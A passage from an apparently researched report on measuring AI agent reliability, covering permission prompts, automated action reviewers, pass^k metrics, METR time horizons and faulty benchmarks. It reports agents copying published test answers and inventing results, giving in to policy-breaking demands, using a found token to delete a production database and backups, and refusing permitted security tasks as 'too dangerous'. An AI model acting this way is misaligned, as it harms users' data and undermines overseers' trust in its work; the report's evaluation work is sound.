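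Perfectly restoring an agent to its state just before an error may not be enough to prevent failure. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

### Asking a person

Many products ask the user to approve risky actions, but people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

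Using both checks would hardly have been better than using the classifier alone. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two checks together would have stopped 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16 of the 116.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with real projects. But in practice, Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few larger decisions. They may also reject plans out of taste rather than because they found an error.

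People do better when they check finished work, though they still miss most silent failures. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect, and the researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%.

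Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Seeing the agent fail made them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. These numbers are small, and some defects were much harder to find than others.

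A clearer display doesn't necessarily make human monitoring more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident with this interface, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Automated review in production

Automated reviewers don't get tired, but developers still face a tradeoff between missed errors and false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this tradeoff in a two-stage classifier. The first stage makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and the second uses reasoning to review whatever the first flagged.

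| | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted, so the true miss rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

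The false-alarm rate of 0.4% applies to every checked action. If false alarms were independent, an attempt with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one. With the first stage alone, the chance would reach 83% after only 20 actions. Anthropic therefore doesn't stop the attempt after a block. The agent learns the reason and looks for another way, and the system asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This lowers d in the earlier formula, because most false alarms lead to a retry instead of ending the task.

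OpenAI made a similar choice for the automated reviewer that checks all its internal code changes. It accepts somewhat more missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that interrupts them too often.

Some evidence suggests that automated review reduces harm in real use. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and another model judged the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

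OpenAI has published figures from its own use of a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by the coding agent Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted workspace and needed no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

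These figures show how rarely the reviewer interrupts, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were mistakes. In a separate test on invented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the reviewer caught 90.3%. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. If those users were as quick to approve as Anthropic's users, some of these actions should have been denied, and the test would count the reviewer's wrong approvals as correct.

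## How is the reliability of a whole agent measured?

A developer who changes a harness or adds a monitor has to test the agent on whole tasks to find out whether it now fails less often. The simplest measure is the mean success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by total attempts. Most of the success rates in the earlier sections are means.

### Two agents with the same average

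The two refund agents from the first section have the same mean success rate, 80%, even though they fail in different ways. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while agent B fails every exchange, which make up a fifth of its tasks, and succeeds on all the others. For agent A, the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed (pass^5) is 0.8^5, or 33%, and the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2^5, or nearly 100%. For agent B, both figures are 80%, because repeating a task never changes its result.

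| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds (mean success rate) | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of five attempts at the same task succeeds (pass@5) | almost 100% | 80% |
| All five attempts at the same task succeed (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |
| One attempt at each of five random tasks, all successful | 33% | 33% |

The last row, which is easy to confuse with pass^5, shows the chance that an agent correctly serves all five customers when each brings a different request. That chance is 33% for both agents, so Agent B's high pass^5 doesn't mean that it fails fewer customers.

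Real agents fall between these extremes. In 2024, the best agent that Yao and colleagues tested in their simulated shop, which used GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%. It was just under 25%, so the agent succeeded much more reliably on some tasks than on others.

### Estimating pass^k and pass@k

Researchers first used pass@k to evaluate programs written by language models, because software tests can show which of several candidate programs works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") with τ-bench, because a customer-service agent has to be right every time.

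To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimates for one task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The evaluator then averages the results over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in five of eight attempts at a task, and k is 3. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight attempts. All three attempts succeeded in ten of these, so pass^3 is 10/56, or 18%. All three failed in one, so pass@3 is 55/56, or 98%.

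Cubing the observed success rate instead would give (5/8)^3, or 24%. This method overestimates pass^3 on average, because an observed rate above the true rate raises the cube more than one equally far below lowers it. Counting the groups of attempts avoids this bias. Evaluators also have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging, because raising the overall mean to the power of k would give 33% for agent B as well as agent A.

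An agent's pass^k depends on what changes between attempts. In τ-bench, the request and the database stay the same, and only the outputs of the two language models vary. Real customers with the same problem also differ in how clearly they explain it and in what their records contain, so an agent may be less consistent with them than it is on τ-bench.

### Choosing a measure

For actions that an agent can't undo, such as payments, pass^k is the better guide. For work that somebody can check and easily retry, such as writing a program, pass@k is more useful. This holds only if the checker recognises a successful attempt and the failed ones do no damage. An agent with a high pass@5 on refunds could pay the wrong customer four times before it pays the right one. A company that handles many different requests once each can use the mean success rate to estimate how many will fail.

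The choice of metric can change how far apart models appear to be. On APIFlow-Bench, the test made of chained subtasks, Wan and colleagues found that the scores of 19 models were within 7 percentage points of each other on pass@5 but spread over 44 points on pass^5.

The value of k should also match how the agent will be used. An agent with a 99% chance of completing a nightly accounting job has a 95% chance of succeeding five nights in a row, but only a 74% chance of succeeding every night for 30 nights.

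Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published common advice on repeated attempts in July 2026, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). They advise evaluators to:

- run several attempts at each test item and record how many;
- explain how they combined the attempts, for example with pass@k, a majority vote or a mean;
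- report the uncertainty of the result;
- keep the full traces, along with the model version and settings.

They also point out that a model's outputs can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how the provider processes requests. The guidance doesn't set a minimum number of attempts, and its examples don't include pass^k. It formally excludes tests of agents, but the network considers many of the practices relevant to them and refers evaluators to Rabanser and colleagues' work on agent reliability.

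The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on the same problems. In *New Report*, which announces guidance on statistical models, NIST warns that common ways of analysing test results can confuse different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. NIST also invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton researchers responded with their findings on agent reliability in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

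### Grading the final state

All of these measures depend on judging whether each attempt succeeded. Where a task changes records, evaluators can compare the final database with the correct one, as in τ-bench. The agent can take any route to that state, but the task must have only one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote instructions for each simulated customer, ran an agent, and reworded the instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved. They later read 40 failed attempts by GPT-4o and found that the customer's instructions were at fault in four of them.

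For programming tasks, evaluators usually run software tests on the agent's code. The tests check whether the code behaves correctly in the cases they cover, but not whether anyone would want to maintain it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed the tests.

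Answers in words are harder to grade by program. A search for the text "48210" would reject the correct answer "48,210" and could accept a reply that contains the number by coincidence. Wan and colleagues therefore had agents fill in an answer card with separate fields, and their grader compared each field as a number, an amount of money, a piece of text or a set. For most tasks, they also planted a distinctive value that the simulated service returned only through the correct call. An agent would not have the right value if it guessed or used an outdated version of the service, which returned different numbers.

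Wan and colleagues tested the grader on three cases before using it. It had to fail an attempt that did nothing, pass the reference solution, and fail a reference solution with deliberately corrupted evidence. An independent reviewer then found six ways to fool the finished grader. All six came from programming mistakes, which the team corrected. The reviewer made only one pass, so other mistakes may remain.

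Some results, such as the politeness of a reply to an angry customer, can't be checked against a fixed answer. Evaluators often have a language model judge these against written criteria. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues warn in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) that such judges can favor longer answers and the outputs of models similar to themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare the judge's verdicts with people's on a representative sample. Wan and colleagues allowed their model judge only to propose changing a pass to a fail, and its verdicts did not affect the published ranking.

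### Auditing the traces

Grading attempts by their final state gives very different failures the same score. An agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project's code each count as one failure. A trace audit, in which people or programs examine the record of each attempt, can distinguish these failures and can also show when the test itself was at fault.

Kirgis and colleagues audited the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, using attempts by 13 models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5:

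1. They looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time, and for tasks where better models failed more often than weaker ones. Both patterns suggest a faulty task.
2. They read these attempts and wrote criteria for recognising a fault.
3. They gave two language models the instructions, the trace, the agent's result and the answer key, but not the grade. The models judged whether the attempt should have passed.
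4. They checked each task by hand.

The audit found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated passenger, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When the researchers left out these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that pass^5 on the faulty tasks was 1.6%.

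The corrected score may still be misleading because the audit started with tasks that agents failed. It was therefore good at finding correct work that the grader had rejected, but less likely to find incorrect work that the grader had accepted. The recheck of successful τ-bench attempts described in the first section found many errors of the second kind.

The researchers also used the traces to measure how often agents gave in to pressure from passengers, which the grades did not show. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated passenger pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, but an airline would want to know about such a difference before choosing an agent.

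Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, describe how to audit traces when there are too many to read them all. They recommend sampling both failures and successes, tasks whose outcome varied between attempts, and attempts that hit a limit. Successes with suspiciously few steps are also worth reading, because the agent may have found a shortcut.

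In the researchers' example, agents attempted 40 cybersecurity challenges ten times each and did worse than expected. The traces showed that some agents had declined to carry out steps that they called "too dangerous". The researchers searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals worded differently. They then had a language model sort the traces into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the model sometimes tried to solve the challenge itself, so the researchers rewrote its instructions.

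Dubois and colleagues recommend making the model cite the relevant lines of the trace, because models sometimes report things that aren't there. People should also label a sample of the traces without seeing the model's verdicts. The sample has to include traces in which the model found nothing, or people won't find what it missed there.

Critics object that this only moves the reliability problem to the evaluator, which now depends on a model to read long traces. The previous section gives this objection some support, since the best models agreed with human annotators on the decisive mistake in only about half of failed traces. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than acting correctly over thousands of steps. An audit is therefore more trustworthy for checking whether the agent issued a refund before the customer confirmed it than for explaining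 why the agent failed.

Evaluators also need to count each behaviour separately for successful and failed attempts. If agents looked up the answers only in attempts that failed, the cheating did not raise the score.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A success rate of 80% means little without knowing how hard the tasks were. METR's time horizon, the measure behind Ord's half-lives, takes account of difficulty by using the time a person needs. METR calculates it in four steps:

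1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task, since √(1 × 4) = 2. Where there are no usable times, METR relies on estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, currently six. Each attempt either passes or fails. On tasks with a continuous score, the agent must match a human standard to pass. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating and change the grade if necessary.
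3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has two parameters, the 50% horizon h and a slope β that controls how quickly success falls:

success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

If t equals h, this gives 1/2. A note from METR in March 2026 gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

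horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1. For p = 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so the 80% horizon is one hour. For p = 99%, 1/p − 1 is about 0.0101, so the 99% horizon is about 2.4 minutes.

The slope affects the horizon much more at high success rates. In METR's 2025 data, 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which corresponds to slopes from 1 down to about 0.77. With a slope of 0.77 instead of 1, the agent's 80% horizon would be 40 minutes instead of an hour, and its 99% horizon would be about 38 seconds instead of 2.4 minutes.

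### What the horizon depends on

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the project, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do four hours of an experienced employee's work.

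An experiment in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* shows how much a task's measured length depends on who is timed. METR gave its own software issues to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One issue involved adding simple comments to ten files. The maintainers needed less than five minutes, a contractor took more than an hour and a half, and models failed in all 30 attempts. The contractor's time fits these failures better, since they would be surprising on a task that takes less than five minutes.

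The task times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length. The times for long tasks are the least certain. The task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) has 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

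The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fitting a logistic curve means assuming that a tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty whether the task starts at three minutes or at thirty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found, using results from 26 AI systems, that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily for longer tasks. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

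The shape of the curve can also make a model's horizon fall when its record improves. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make it slope more gently. A gentler slope raises the predicted success on long tasks and lowers it on medium ones. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon to more than two hours.

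### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

Companies that need reliable agents would want the 99% horizon most, but METR publishes only the 50% and 80% figures. METR says that measuring the 99% horizon would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short and so would be harder to design and time. It says the result would also be more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred has a faulty grader that rejects every answer, a perfect agent scores 99% and looks the same as an agent that really fails 1% of the time.

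Even the 50% horizon can be misread, because it could describe an agent that has a 50% chance on every task of that length, like agent A, or one that always solves half of them, like agent B. METR checked this for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

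If an agent had a 50% chance of passing each attempt at every task, it would pass all six attempts on only about 1.6% of tasks. GPT-5 was therefore far more consistent on individual tasks than its 50% horizon suggests. If the pattern held over many more attempts, its pass^k on these tasks would not fall below about a third, and its pass@k would not rise above about two thirds. But six attempts are too few to establish that an agent always succeeds on a task. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task would pass all six attempts 53% of the time, so GPT-5 might occasionally fail some of the tasks it passed all six times.

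## When is a measured failure rate wrong?

Six successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, and even after a few hundred, it may still fail often enough for a business to notice. Running more trials makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct a faulty test. Even a failure rate measured accurately in testing can be wrong for real customers, who may behave differently from the simulated ones.

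### How many clean attempts are enough?

Suppose a refund agent has a failure rate of p and its attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts show no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 attempts without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

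A single failure in 300 attempts raises the upper bound to 1.6%, and the evaluator would then need about 475 attempts in total, with no further failures, to get it below 1%. Good agents often fail a test that requires 300 attempts without a failure. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing. Worse agents can also pass by chance, especially when a developer tests many versions. If 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes.

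The rule assumes that each attempt is a new, randomly chosen request. Suppose the shop instead tests 30 requests ten times each. If the agent always gets the same result on the same request, the 300 attempts provide no more information than 30, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Real agents are less consistent than that. The formula for the effective number of votes also works here, with ρ as the correlation between two attempts at the same task. For T tasks with m attempts each,

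effective number of attempts = T × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the shop's 300 attempts give about as much information as 55 independent ones. Repeating the same 30 requests more times would hardly help, because even unlimited attempts would give only as much information as 60 independent ones.

Different tasks can also resemble each other. *Taxi* (2026) reports on four agents that judged 2,737 warnings from a program that looks for security flaws in code. All four misjudged 574 of the warnings, but would have misjudged only about 120 if their errors had been independent. One software project supplied 803 of the warnings, and all four agents were wrong on 265 (33%) of these, compared with 16% of the others. The same agents would have had a higher measured failure rate if a larger share of the warnings had come from that project.

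METR allows for this when calculating the uncertainty of its time horizons. It repeatedly draws random samples from its results, first choosing families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the horizon each time. The resulting range often extends from half the estimate to twice the estimate. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. When it left out its public tasks, about 15% of the total, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because of a handful of tasks on which the model did very well.

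### Ten runs, ten scores

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an unchanged agent's score varies between runs. They tested three models in two harnesses, with two temperature settings for each combination, on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

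Across ten runs of each configuration, the best and worst results differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An evaluator who ran Qwen3-32B once in one harness, for example, could have reported any failure rate from 73.6% to 78.6%. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Two runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and a small early difference could lead the agent to try a different solution.

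An evaluator needs more runs to detect a smaller difference. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs because random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

Reruns show only part of the uncertainty because they reuse the same tasks. The standard deviation of Qwen3-32B's ten scores was 1.4 points. It would have been about 1.9 points if each run had used 500 new problems of the same kind. These two numbers imply that ρ is a little under 0.5, so the value in the shop example is realistic, at least for this agent.

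The computers that run a test can also change the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that come with recommended amounts of memory and processing power. Anthropic kept the model and harness the same but used six different resource limits. Under the strictest limit, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, 0.5% did, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

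As resources increased to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors became rarer, but the success rate did not clearly change because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, agents could use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of data-science software, and under a tight limit the computer ran out of memory before they had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory.

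A tight memory limit raises the measured failure rate, and the increase is misleading if the agent will have more memory in real use. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the success rate by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks they can't run. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. Leaving out tasks lowers the measured failure rate if they are harder than the rest and raises it if they are easier. Crashes can also go uncounted. One harness issued ordinary-looking answers after a content filter had stopped the agent.

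### Tests that fail good work

A faulty test can make an agent look better or worse than it is:

| Fault in the test | Effect on the measured failure rate |
|---|---|
| The answer key breaks the policy | Too high for agents that follow the policy, too low for agents that break it in the same way |
| The grader accepts only one of several valid outcomes | Too high |
| The grader requires something the instructions leave out | Too high |
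| The grader checks only part of the work | Too low |
| The agent can find the published answer | Too low |

The airline tasks in τ-bench contain several of these faults. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) corrected the answers to 24 of the 50 tasks. In one task, a passenger complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. In another task, the key accepted only one total for the passenger's checked bags, though others were equally valid.

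The instructions were also unclear in 31 of the 50 tasks. For example, a simulated customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card," but the grader accepted only one of them.

Correcting the tasks changed both the failure rates and the order of the models. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Failure rate on the original tasks | Failure rate on the corrected tasks |
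|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 50.7% | 41.5% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first after the corrections. The original gaps between the models were small enough to be due to chance, but the corrections clearly helped GPT-5 much more than Qwen. Some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions, which real customers don't always give.

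People can disagree about which tasks are faulty. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, and learned of the earlier audit only after finishing their own. The two audits had 20 faulty tasks in common and listed 29 in total.

Cao and colleagues rechecked successful attempts and found that the grader for these tasks also passes some bad work. There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out, so an evaluator has to audit both failures and successes.

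Faults are common in programming tests too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while human software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI had recommended the test as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

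Some tests required code details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working programs. Others checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete program could pass. The engineers chose weak checking as the main problem for 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it for 4.1%, so the agents may have underestimated how often bad work passes.

The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, these models must pass at least a third of the broken ones. A high score can therefore come partly from the same faults that make other agents' scores too low.

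### Agents that look up the answer

Many programming tests use problems that people have already solved in public. An agent with web access can copy the published solution, as DeepSeek and Qwen models did in 71% of the early attempts that Liu and Han discarded. An agent can also find the solution without the web if the project's stored history includes later versions of the code.

Such copying lowers the measured failure rate, but by less than it would if the agent failed every task whose answer it had copied. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, examined attempts at SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, Claude's failure rate rose from 12.9% to 27.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, rose from 25.3% to 46.0%.

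In the first test, Opus had retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks, yet its success rate fell by only 14 points without access to the fixes. It could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks by itself. Part of the drop may not be due to the missing fixes, since restricting the internet can also prevent an agent from reading documentation that a programmer would normally use.

Agents also don't always use the answers they find. In traces that Kapoor and colleagues examined, one agent found the answer to its question in a published dataset and carried on without it. Another agent was supposed to reproduce a scientific result by running a program. When the program produced errors, the agent edited the file to insert invented numbers. Blocking web access would prevent agents from finding published answers online, but not from inventing results.

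### Different customers, different failure rate

Even a sound test measures the failure rate only for its own mix of requests. Suppose the refund agent fails on 5% of ordinary requests and on 40% of those in which the customer presses for an exception to the policy. If a tenth of the test requests are of the second kind, the measured failure rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

If 30% of the shop's real customers press for exceptions, the failure rate in use is 15.5%, even though the agent is the same. Kirgis and colleagues point out that users will respond to an agent by trying to persuade it. Customers who discover that it gives in may press for exceptions more often, so the failure rate can rise after the agent goes into service.

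The wording of a request also affects the failure rate. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* compares agents' accuracy on the sound airline tasks before and after changes to the tasks. Even the eight most robust agents kept only 84% to 98% of their accuracy when the evaluators reworded the prompts. An agent that originally succeeded on 59.2% of the tasks and kept 84% of that accuracy would fail on about 50% of them, up from about 41%. The same eight agents kept at least 97% of their accuracy when the evaluators injected faults, so testing only for faults would have missed their main weakness.

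### When the agent changes after the test

A company that uses a hosted model doesn't fully control its agent, because the provider can change the model's settings, the harness or the computers the model runs on. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers, runs customer-service tasks continuously because the score depends on the provider as well as the model.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the company's own account of how three such changes made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026:

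- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users complained, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness deleted it on every later turn as well. The agent forgot why it had made earlier edits and began to repeat itself.
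- On 16 April, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless a task needed more. The quality of the code fell, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

The service that lets other companies use the models directly was not affected, so a test of the model by itself would have found nothing. Anthropic's tests of the whole agent also missed the problems at first. Code reviews, automated tests and trials by employees did not catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company.

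The new instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for both models checked. If scores vary between runs as much as they do on SWE-bench Verified, comparing one run before the change with one run after it would usually miss a 3-point drop.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes these instructions, and it plans to have more employees use the same version as its customers. Its account doesn't give the agent's failure rate before or during the incident, so we don't know how much it affected users.

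### Nine seconds

Rare failures are the hardest to measure. If an agent does something disastrous in one attempt out of 10,000, there is a 97% chance that a test of 300 attempts will miss it. A company whose agent makes 1,000 attempts a day would see it about once every ten days.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, have published accounts from both sides. Abdelwahab works for Railway, the company that hosted the database. Together with Crane's statements in ITPro, they give this sequence:

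1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when a login credential didn't match.
2. It looked for a way to fix the problem and found a Railway access token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account.
3. It used the token to send Railway a command that deleted a storage volume. The volume held the company's live data.
4. Railway's software accepted the token and carried out the deletion immediately. The backups of the volume disappeared too.

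Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an outage of 30 hours and significant data loss. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered the database with all the customer's data.

The same deletion through Railway's website would have been delayed by 48 hours, and the customer could have cancelled it in that time. The older programming interface had no delay. Railway has since added one, which would limit the damage from a similar mistake even if agents make it just as often.

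More attempts in an ordinary test would probably not have revealed this danger. An evaluator usually gives the agent a separate copy of the data and no access to anything else. The agent then can't delete a live database, so the measured rate of this failure would be zero after any number of attempts. To find the risk, an evaluator would have to leave a realistic but harmless token on the test computer and check whether the agent uses it.

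OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes another, similar case from 2026, in which Claude Code deleted the servers and backups of DataTalks.Club, a website run by Alexey Grigorev, while moving it to a new server. These incidents prove that such failures happen, but their frequency is unknown because nobody has published how many comparable attempts ended safely.

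The failure rate also doesn't reflect how much damage each failure does. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts. If 100 fail and each failure costs $5 to correct, the total cost is $500. If one fails but destroys a database worth $50,000, the failure rate is a hundred times lower and the cost is a hundred times higher. A company therefore needs a separate estimate for its worst failures, and making them impossible may be better than trying to measure them.

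### Comparing tests with real use

The most direct way to check whether a test predicts failures in real use would be to measure the same version of an agent in both, with the same definition of failure. Published comparisons of this kind are very hard to find. Companies have records of real use, but they rarely know which attempts failed silently and have little reason to publish the failures they find.

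*AlphaEval* (2026) comes fairly close to measuring failure in real use, because its 94 tasks come from companies that use agents in their main business. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. Average scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, so the score for a company's own field may matter more to it than the overall score. But *AlphaEval* is still a test built from realistic tasks, and it doesn't report how often the same agents fail when the companies use them.

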